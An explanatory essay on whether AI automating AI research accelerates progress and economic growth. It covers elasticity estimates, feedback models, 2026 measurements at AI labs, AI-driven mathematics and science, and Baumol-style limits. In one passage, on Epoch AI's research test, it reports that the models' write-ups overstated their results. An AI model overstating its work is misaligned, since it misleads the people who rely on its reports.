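| 0 | 1.41 | 30 | no limit |

A guess of 2 corresponds to a θ of −1, and a guess of 20 corresponds to a θ just below 0. In either case, doubling the amount of thinking makes AI research 33% to 41% faster.

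Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking and computing replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make the two inputs good substitutes.

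The result reverses if only experiments close in size to the largest models are useful. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, yet companies spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if experiments and researchers were complements. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking can't make up for a missing experiment at all.

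Neither estimate deserves much weight, partly because there are only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for the computing used for experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, the ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, so we can't learn from the data what happens when that number changes. Allowing for the size of training runs also changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first estimate were right.

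In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2025) thinks θ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Economists usually estimate θ from roughly twofold changes in the ratio of workers to machines, while forecasts of an intelligence explosion apply it to changes of a thousandfold or more. The estimates also count additional workers, not faster or cleverer ones. Davidson also doubts the limits on research speed that the estimates imply. At a θ of −0.4, trillions of perfect researchers could make progress only about six times as fast, even though they could stop hopeless experiments early, test ideas at a smaller scale and tune every piece of software. He considers any limit below a tenfold speedup implausible, but this is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement.

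Davidson also questions whether the number of experiments stays fixed. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and better algorithms don't allow more of those. Davidson replies that the largest training runs grew faster than the stock of chips over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

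A reader on LessWrong argued from history that computing and research labour are not strong complements. Computing for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, and research labour perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, so large a change in their ratio should have made one a hard limit and more of the other nearly worthless, but companies still pay heavily for both. Davidson accepted this as evidence against a θ below −0.2 in the simple model, but found it weaker when the second input is the number of large experiments, because that number has changed much less. Another reader objected that computing had also become far cheaper relative to wages, so companies would have shifted towards it even if it replaced researchers rather poorly.

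The first reader also asked what would happen to OpenAI if its staff thought ten times more slowly and none of them was better than today's median employee. Progress would presumably be much slower. It would be an odd coincidence if thinking speed mattered a great deal up to today's level but hardly at all beyond it. A sceptic could answer that the slow company would have spare chips, whereas real researchers keep asking for more chips. But real companies also pay very high salaries for talent, which suggests that neither chips nor talent is a hard limit yet.

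### When research adds researchers

So far, thinking speed has doubled once and stayed there. A feedback loop could keep raising it. In the growth equation, a 1% rise in A makes the next percentage gain β% harder. Suppose the same 1% rise also increases research effort by f%. Progress then accelerates if:

λ × f > β

In words, each advance has to add more to research than it adds to the difficulty of the next advance. If it adds less, growth settles at a steady rate that is higher than it would be without feedback:

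long-run growth rate of A = λ × growth of research effort from other sources / (β − λ × f)

With λ = 1, β = 3 and other research effort growing 3% a year, growth is 1% a year without feedback. It rises to 2% when f is 1.5 and 6% when f is 2.5. If f is 3 or more, the growth rate keeps rising over time.

For AI software, A is efficiency, the work a model does per unit of computing. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. So f is 1, and progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1. When growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and there is historical data on both. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

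Tadepalli collects the published estimates and adds one for AI models in general, where efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The last column of the table below shows what each estimate implies when λ is 1.

| Kind of software | λ/β | Change in the growth rate each time efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | falls 13% |
| AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | rises 5% |
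| Computer vision | 1.26 | rises 15% |
| Language models | 1.89 | rises 39% |

The differences between the estimates matter more than whether one falls just above or below 1. At 1.07, progress accelerates, but efficiency would have to double about 15 times before its growth rate doubled, compared with about two doublings at 1.89. Tadepalli's figure also has a wide 95% interval, from 0.45 to 2.52.

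These figures apply once AI does all the research. Tadepalli also considers the earlier period, when people still do some of the tasks. Progress then accelerates only if the share of tasks that AI can't do also shrinks fast enough. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, but Epoch AI has made a first attempt with more than sixty, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI can do it. Tadepalli instead uses the *time horizon* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures for each model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

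The longest time horizon of any AI model has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses human completion times for 96 METR tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Better software accounts for a little under half of this progress, and more computing for the rest. Counting only the software, the return on this side is 3.45, and anything above 1 is enough. This estimate is probably too favourable, because METR's tasks have clear goals, unlike deciding what to study.

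Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli states that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The model leaves out computing for experiments, which could change the answer. If experiments count for half of research effort, θ is 0 and the number of experiments stays fixed, doubling the AI researchers raises research effort by only 41%. Then f is one half and λ/β has to be above 2, which is higher than any estimate in the table. With θ below 0, Whitfill and Wu show that fixed computing eventually stops the acceleration unless β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find, which they consider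 fairly implausible. But if Davidson is right that better algorithms multiply useful experiments along with researchers, f goes back to 1. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether many small experiments can replace a few large ones. Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel would reduce f in either case.

### Feedback through the rest of research

Over several years, the quality and number of chips change, because better AI can help design chips and a richer economy can buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors with both kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, advances in one sector make research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising,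 if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

In this model, automating about 8% of tasks doubles growth, and automating about 13% makes it explosive. The formula for long-run growth helps explain why the two figures are close. As automation strengthens the feedback, β − λ × f shrinks towards zero, so growth rises slowly at first and then very steeply. In the simple version above, growth doubles halfway to the threshold for explosive growth.

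Such small shares can matter because the machines improve much faster than the number of researchers grows. Moore's law gives a rough idea of the effect's size. If chips did 8% of research tasks, improved by 35% a year and had a θ of 0 with the other tasks, they would add 2.8 percentage points a year to the growth of research effort. People doing the other 92% would add about the same if their numbers grew 3% a year. Research effort would therefore grow almost twice as fast as before, even without feedback.

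In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity, the point at which the model's output becomes infinite, within six years. Real output can't become infinite, so the six years are better read as the time until some limit outside the model constrains growth. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as automation keeps advancing fast enough.

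### Measurements from late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies and outsiders had begun to measure the loop. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

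The main measure, an index of benchmark scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

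*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If so, AI alone multiplied the speed of progress by about 1.8. With a duplication exponent of 0.5, that would require more than three times as much effective research effort. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which suggests that computing isn't a tight limit at the present scale. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

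Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. One doubling doesn't establish that it will. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Handing over that much work can speed up research even if λ × f is well below β, but the gain ends when there are no more tasks to hand over.

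Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress, if AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing in November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

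Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and investment in the organisation. In an interview published by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

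Both statements could be true, because as ideas get harder to find, the laboratory may have needed AI just to keep its index rising at a steady rate. The contrast with Anthropic is harder to explain, since both companies' figures compare an index with its own past trend. Anthropic may have handed over more of its research to AI, or part of its measured acceleration may come from the choice of index and starting date.

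OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. If the agents took no time and the 46% were typical of all research, research would be at most 1.85 times as fast under Amdahl's law. The real gain could easily be smaller, because researchers have to check which tasks succeeded and probably hand over the ones that suit the agents.

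Code output is easier to measure than research progress, but it is a poor guide to how fast research is moving. Anthropic reported in October that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that faster coding can raise code output only so far if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If coding took half of everyone's time, for example, output could at most double. A 45-fold rise therefore means either that engineers have found ways to use code in place of other work, such as building an idea instead of debating it, or that much of the extra code has little value. Others at METR dispute Kwa's assumptions. One person who discussed the argument online said they now test many more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

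In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on a complete piece of research. It asked them to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published but the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, the best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not match it.

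That is only one invention, and a model could fail at it and still be very good at others. But the result fits a wider pattern. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* observes that recent tests have mostly found progress where success is easy to verify. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

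A company can get a large speed-up from such agents if its own staff choose the questions and judge the answers. Even so, Anthropic's figures are hard to reconcile. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and changed nothing else, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, well short of the 1.8 times that METR's estimates imply. Either Claude also speeds up much of the work that people still lead, or AI has contributed less to the acceleration than METR estimates.

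## What AI has done for mathematics and the sciences so far

Pure mathematics should gain the most from faster thinking, because mathematicians don't even have to wait for training runs. If they write a proof in Lean, a formal proof language, a computer can do most of the checking by verifying each step.

### Mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had a solution. In the six months to early December 2026, AI systems and people working with them resolved 32. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year brought four. At most 31 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, so the recent pace is at least 70 times the old one. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent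 Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's Claude models in November.

Mathematics as a whole has probably sped up by much less than 70 times. Problems become famous partly because people keep failing to solve them, so the human record on such a list is bound to look poor. The pace also can't last on a fixed list. At 64 solutions a year, the remaining 68 problems would be solved in about 13 months, and progress would then depend on finding good new questions, which the count doesn't measure.

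Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that disprove a general claim) made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. djbinder therefore found no support for some mathematicians' suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

Most of the change came within a few months. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined five older lists, including David Hilbert's from 1900 and the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and found only three problems that AI had helped to solve that year. Longer lists provide more data, but their earlier rates of solution are less reliable. On Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Some of those solutions were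 years old, and people had only just rediscovered or verified them.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI's model completely solved 63% of these 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. They estimate that the computing for a typical result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the full cost per result was between $1,100 and $11,000.

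One of the papers ruled out exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis in a quarter of the region where they had still been possible. Before that, mathematicians had ruled out only a sliver. The result would normally have been a landmark for decades, but the proof of the full hypothesis followed 45 days later.

Checking and understanding the results takes longer. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean. Experts have to read the rest. Even with a Lean proof, someone must confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which is fairly normal for research mathematics.

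The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems computers can't solve efficiently, even approximately. She couldn't read OpenAI's proof of it without help from AI.

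Aaronson also knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. One of the papers gives a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation engineers constantly use to process sound and images. The method replaces a factor of log n in the running time with log n to the power 0.9999999999999. For a list of a billion billion numbers, that would save less than a trillionth of the work, even if the new method added no work elsewhere. Aaronson expects practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas behind the proofs. If he is right, part of mathematics is now limited by how fast people can read, unless AI also takes over applying the ideas.

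### Software flaws and faster algorithms

Other kinds of research done entirely on computers haven't all sped up. *How much has discovery accelerated?* gives yearly counts of security flaws in widely used software. The table extrapolates the 2026 figures to a full year at the same pace.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
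| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

The additional flaws aren't all trivial. In cURL, the share with a low severity rating fell from seven of nine to 22 of 36. But AI gets credit for only 11% of the Firefox flaws and about 1% of Microsoft's, so some of the rise may come from people spending more on the search. The number of flaws that attackers used rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number disclosed rose by 45%. Attacks can come months or years after a disclosure, so the gap may narrow.

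Algorithms have not shown the same acceleration. The August analysis followed seven long-running efforts to make programs faster or better, including the chess program Stockfish and the competition to train NanoGPT efficiently, and found no clear change in pace. Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the standard chess rating scale since 2013, and AI has contributed only one small patch to it. AI's five contributions to NanoGPT account for a fairly small share of its total progress.

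This is puzzling, because a computer can test a change to Stockfish cheaply and score it automatically. AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, or people may have spent less on this kind of search than on finding security flaws. Or the easy improvements may already have been made, since thousands of people have worked on Stockfish, whereas old software evidently still contained many flaws that nobody had looked for. Research that doesn't depend on the physical world can therefore progress rapidly, but it doesn't always.

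### What scientists say and do

Chemistry and biology have no agreed list of open problems, and scientists in these fields mostly judge each other's work by its quality. The best recent evidence comes from records of how scientists use AI and from asking them about it. Three large studies appeared between September and November 2026, all from companies that sell AI to scientists. These companies have data that outsiders lack, but none of the studies counts discoveries.

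*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, draws on a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. Nearly half of those surveyed use AI every day. On average they report saving just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

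How much this time saving increases research depends on which work the saved hours come from. If a scientist did nothing but research for 40 hours a week and now finished the same work in 33, using the other seven hours for more research would raise output by 21%. But most scientists also teach, review papers and sit on committees. In SciNet, a dataset of scientific tasks, research takes up only 37% of their working time, or about 15 hours of a 40-hour week. If the seven hours came from the other duties and all went into research, research time would rise by nearly half. Both figures depend on scientists correctly remembering how long the work used to take, and neither accounts for research held up by experiments.

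Scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and that checking AI output takes substantial time. Most laboratories probably had more ideas than they could test even before AI arrived, but the backlog's growth suggests that AI has sped up the supply of ideas more than the testing of them. Some of the new hypotheses may not be worth testing, and scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions.

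OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific use of ChatGPT. When exploring new directions, scientists often asked the AI to propose topics. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or assess it.

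Users asked for clarification, checks or corrections after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. In the accompanying survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. These respondents had chosen to sign up for the product, and the reason they gave most often for their forecast was that they would finish research tasks faster, which is only part of what discovery takes.

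The third study is Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), by Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues. Jones is the economist whose task model explains why slow tasks hold back fast ones. Park's detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), describes the method. The team took 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, 128,914 from the general Claude assistant and 78,135 from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A language model then assigned each session to one of SciNet's 7,262 tasks.

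In a trial on 5,000 artificial transcripts, the model chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time, so the broad categories below should be more reliable than single tasks. The shares of time leave out teaching and other duties.

| Research activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
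| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Analysis and writing together take about 44% of research time. If AI doubled the speed of both and changed nothing else, then by Amdahl's law research would be 28% faster. Gathering data takes slightly more time than analysis but gets far less help from AI, especially when people have to collect the data by hand.

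The team also surveyed 528 researchers, who ranked ideas and data gathering as the most important activities for new discoveries. AI does little of either so far, though its small role in ideas may be partly due to the tool used. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that ideas and hypotheses account for 8% of sessions in Claude Science, Anthropic's specialised research product, which is about the same as the share of time scientists spend on them.

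### Gains that nobody has observed yet

The most quoted numbers in Anthropic's study are estimates of how much more research each field could produce on the same budget. They come from a model. As 新智元 explains, the calculation for AI's current abilities works roughly like this:

1. The survey describes five levels of AI involvement, from none to full automation, which stand for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the human hours in a task.
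2. The team gives each task one of these levels according to a score for how well AI can do it. The score comes from a language model that compares tasks in pairs, much as chess ratings come from games.
3. Adding up the tasks gives the share of hours that AI could take over. It ranges from 27% to 52% across fields, with a median of 38%.
4. Each hour that AI takes over needs 0.2 hours of an AI agent at $30 an hour, so $6 replaces $95 of a researcher's time.
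5. Researchers spend the savings on more research, but the tasks that AI can't speed up hold back the rest.

If AI takes over half the hours in every task, work that used to cost $95 costs $50.50, so the same budget buys 1.88 times as much work. It buys 1.95 times as much if AI takes over 52% of the hours, and 1.34 times as much if AI takes over 27%. Those multiples are close to the top and bottom of the published range. The next table shows that range and a scenario in which AI does all the work that needs no physical activity.

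| Field | Output with current AI, if everyone used it | Output if AI did all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |
| The arts | 1.35 times | 15 to 16 times |

The arts gain even less from current AI than chemistry does, although about 40% of the hours in chemistry are physical work and very few are in the arts. The arts gain so little because their work depends on interpretation, which is hard to score automatically and therefore hard to train an AI to do. Tasks suited to training with automatic scoring got much higher scores for AI ability, with a correlation of 0.78. Physical work becomes the main difference between fields only when AI can do nearly everything else.

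A middle scenario has gains of nearly 8 times in computer science, 7 times in statistics, and 2 to 3 times in laboratory and medical fields. 新智元 describes it as AI doing 75% of the non-physical work. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Jones's model, with the complementarity parameter θ at his usual value of −1, AI doing 75% of the hours would raise output at most 5.2 times. The 75% is probably a minimum that many tasks exceed.

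The limit of about 16 times comes entirely from prices, since $95 divided by $6 is 15.8. If AI cost half as much, the limit would double to about 32. Laboratory fields would gain far less. With 40% of the hours in physical work, Jones's formula gives 3.3 times at the current price and 3.9 times at half that price. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that these figures assume people still do the physical work, so automated laboratories could raise them.

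Full automation in the model also means nobody spends time checking the AI. If a researcher spent six minutes checking each hour of work that AI had replaced, the cost would rise from $6 to $15.50 and the limit would fall from 16 times to about 6 times. Given how much checking scientists reported to Google, leaving out this time seems a large omission for at least the next few years.

Radar Digital adds that the model doesn't fully account for equipment and materials, or the quality of the hypotheses. If the third of research spending that doesn't go to pay stayed the same, a field with no physical work could produce about 4 times as much instead of 16, and a laboratory field about twice as much instead of 3.3 times. This correction matters less for statistics, where equipment takes much less than a third of spending, than for chemistry or for computer science that needs a lot of computing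 power.

The model also includes only the hours researchers work, so a gain in output per dollar isn't the same as a gain in speed, as with the battery on its test rack.

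## From faster research to faster GDP growth

A new battery cell adds almost nothing to GDP while it sits in a laboratory. Engineers have to develop it into a product that a factory can make by the million, investors have to pay for the factory, and customers have to buy the product. Many customers then have to reorganise. A delivery firm that switches to electric vans, for example, needs chargers, different routes and mechanics with new skills. These steps would take time and money even if the research were instant and free.

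### More code, but fewer extra products

Software should reach the economy most easily, because nobody has to build a factory for it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of a gain in coding reaches the finished product. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compares each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, the latest of which are agents that work unsupervised.

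| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. If every doubling of commits raises releases by the same percentage, that percentage is about 19%. People still review the code and decide what to release, and Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI's output and this human work. That corresponds to a complementarity parameter θ of −3, which means human work limits output much more than it would at the −1 that Benjamin Jones uses for research.

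The study also covers four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, and it can barely measure quality. If each release now contains more improvements, the 30% figure understates the gain.

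### Forty years from power station to factory

Physical inventions usually take longer. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as a source of horsepower in the American economy until 1920. Charles Jones explains part of the delay in an essay on AI, translated into Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026). Factory owners had arranged their machines around a central steam engine. To benefit fully from small electric motors, they had to rearrange production and sometimes move to a new site.

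A delay like this postpones the gain from faster research without reducing it. Suppose each year's inventions spread evenly through the economy over 38 years, and the number of inventions per year then doubles permanently. After ten years, only ten of the 38 yearly batches still spreading are double-sized, so growth from inventions is 26% higher than before. That growth takes the full 38 years to double, even if the extra inventions are as good as the old ones.

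AI itself is spreading faster than electricity did. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used it, according to survey figures, and those firms employed 32% of workers. But AI that nobody uses has no economic impact, as Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, told Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Even a company that adopts an AI assistant in an afternoon may need years to build a factory for a battery the assistant helped design.

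### Baumol's cost disease

Even when everyone adopts an improvement, its effect on growth depends on how much people spend on the improved products. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheaper, and people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. Industries with slower productivity growth still have to pay competitive wages, so their products become relatively more expensive. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*.

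A hypothetical economy spends half its money on software and half on nursing care. Productivity grows 10% a year in software and 1% a year in care. The elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, so when software becomes 10% cheaper relative to care, people buy only about 5% more of it relative to care. In a second version of the economy, faster research doubles productivity growth in software to 20% a year.

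| Year | Software's share of spending (10% growth) | Growth of the whole economy | Software's share of spending (20% growth) | Growth of the whole economy | Output in the second economy compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% | 50% | 10.5% | the same |
| 25 | 26% | 3.3% | 10% | 3.0% | 45% higher |
| 50 | 11% | 2.0% | 1% | 1.3% | 22% higher |
| 100 | 1% | 1.1% | under 0.1% | 1.0% | 3% higher |

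At first, doubling progress in software nearly doubles growth. By year 25, the economy with faster software progress is much richer but is growing more slowly than the other, because its people now spend so little on software that further improvements hardly raise growth. Both economies end up growing at about 1% a year, the rate in nursing care. Care is the *weak link*, an essential sector that limits the growth of the whole economy.

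The result depends on the elasticity. If it were 2 instead of 0.5, people would spend a growing share of their money on software, and overall growth would eventually approach the fast sector's rate. Growth could also stay high if software took over some nursing tasks, for example by controlling robots, because those tasks would then move from the slow sector to the fast one.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build a model around such moves. Each newly automated task increases the share of the economy that machines produce, but the goods machines already make keep getting cheaper, which reduces that share. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the two effects can balance and growth is steady. The owners of machines then receive about a third of income, even when machines do almost every task. This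 could reconcile two centuries of automation, from the spinning jenny to computer chips, with the steady growth of the twentieth century. They write that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Aghion and colleagues find that weak links can also prevent explosive growth in research. Combined with Benjamin Jones's model of research, this implies two bottlenecks. Slow tasks limit how much research gains from faster thinking, and slow industries limit how much the economy gains from faster research. For example, suppose doubling thinking speed makes research 23% more productive. If research initially adds one percentage point to growth everywhere, but only half the economy can use the faster research, its contribution to overall growth rises to about 1.12 points. That contribution then falls as spending moves towards the slower half.

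### A growth explosion in slow motion

Weak links can limit how much even very large productivity improvements raise GDP. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that an infinite amount of it would raise GDP by only about 2% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. At the same elasticity, infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by half. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, it would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

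These figures assume that nothing else changes, so workers replaced by machines don't add to output elsewhere. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, twice as many people would be doing those jobs. The effect would then be much larger, with GDP doubling at an elasticity of 0.5 and rising by about 48% at 0.3.

To estimate how quickly weak links might disappear, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti first asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in the past. They call the result a "heroic measurement". By this count, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Without any new automation after 1950, about 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened, even if the existing machines had kept improving. The exact percentages deserve little trust because they rely on ChatGPT's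 answers.

Jones and Tonetti then use the model to project this process forward. Better ideas make machines more productive, so machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which produces more ideas. For research, they set the duplication exponent λ to 1 and the difficulty exponent β to 3, both familiar values. They consider one future in which automation continues at its past pace and another in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

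| | Past pace continues | Whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people in productivity growth | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

If automation continues at its past pace, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them. Growth changes slowly in both cases because the tasks people still do limit the gains from automating the rest.

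The long-run outcome depends on a measure of feedback, Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1 and the population grows at rate n, income per person eventually grows at this rate:

long-run growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

Φ is 2.06 in the computer case and 0.95 in the other. With population growth of 1%, a Φ of 0.95 gives growth of 19% a year and a Φ of 0.90 gives 9%, though only in the very distant future. Nobody can measure Φ well enough to tell 0.90 from 0.95, so the first few decades of the projection are more informative than its end. Φ also doesn't depend on the amount of research, so a one-off doubling of research would bring the acceleration forward but wouldn't determine whether growth explodes.

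The paper is a preliminary draft from March 2026, and its numbers may change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post from July, cites growth of 13% by 2040 for the fastest case. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Jones thinks the future probably lies between normal growth and a dramatic acceleration. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the English original of his essay, he writes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

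Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 and is now an employee of Anthropic. According to a note with the essay, the company approached him after he finished it.

### What GDP leaves out

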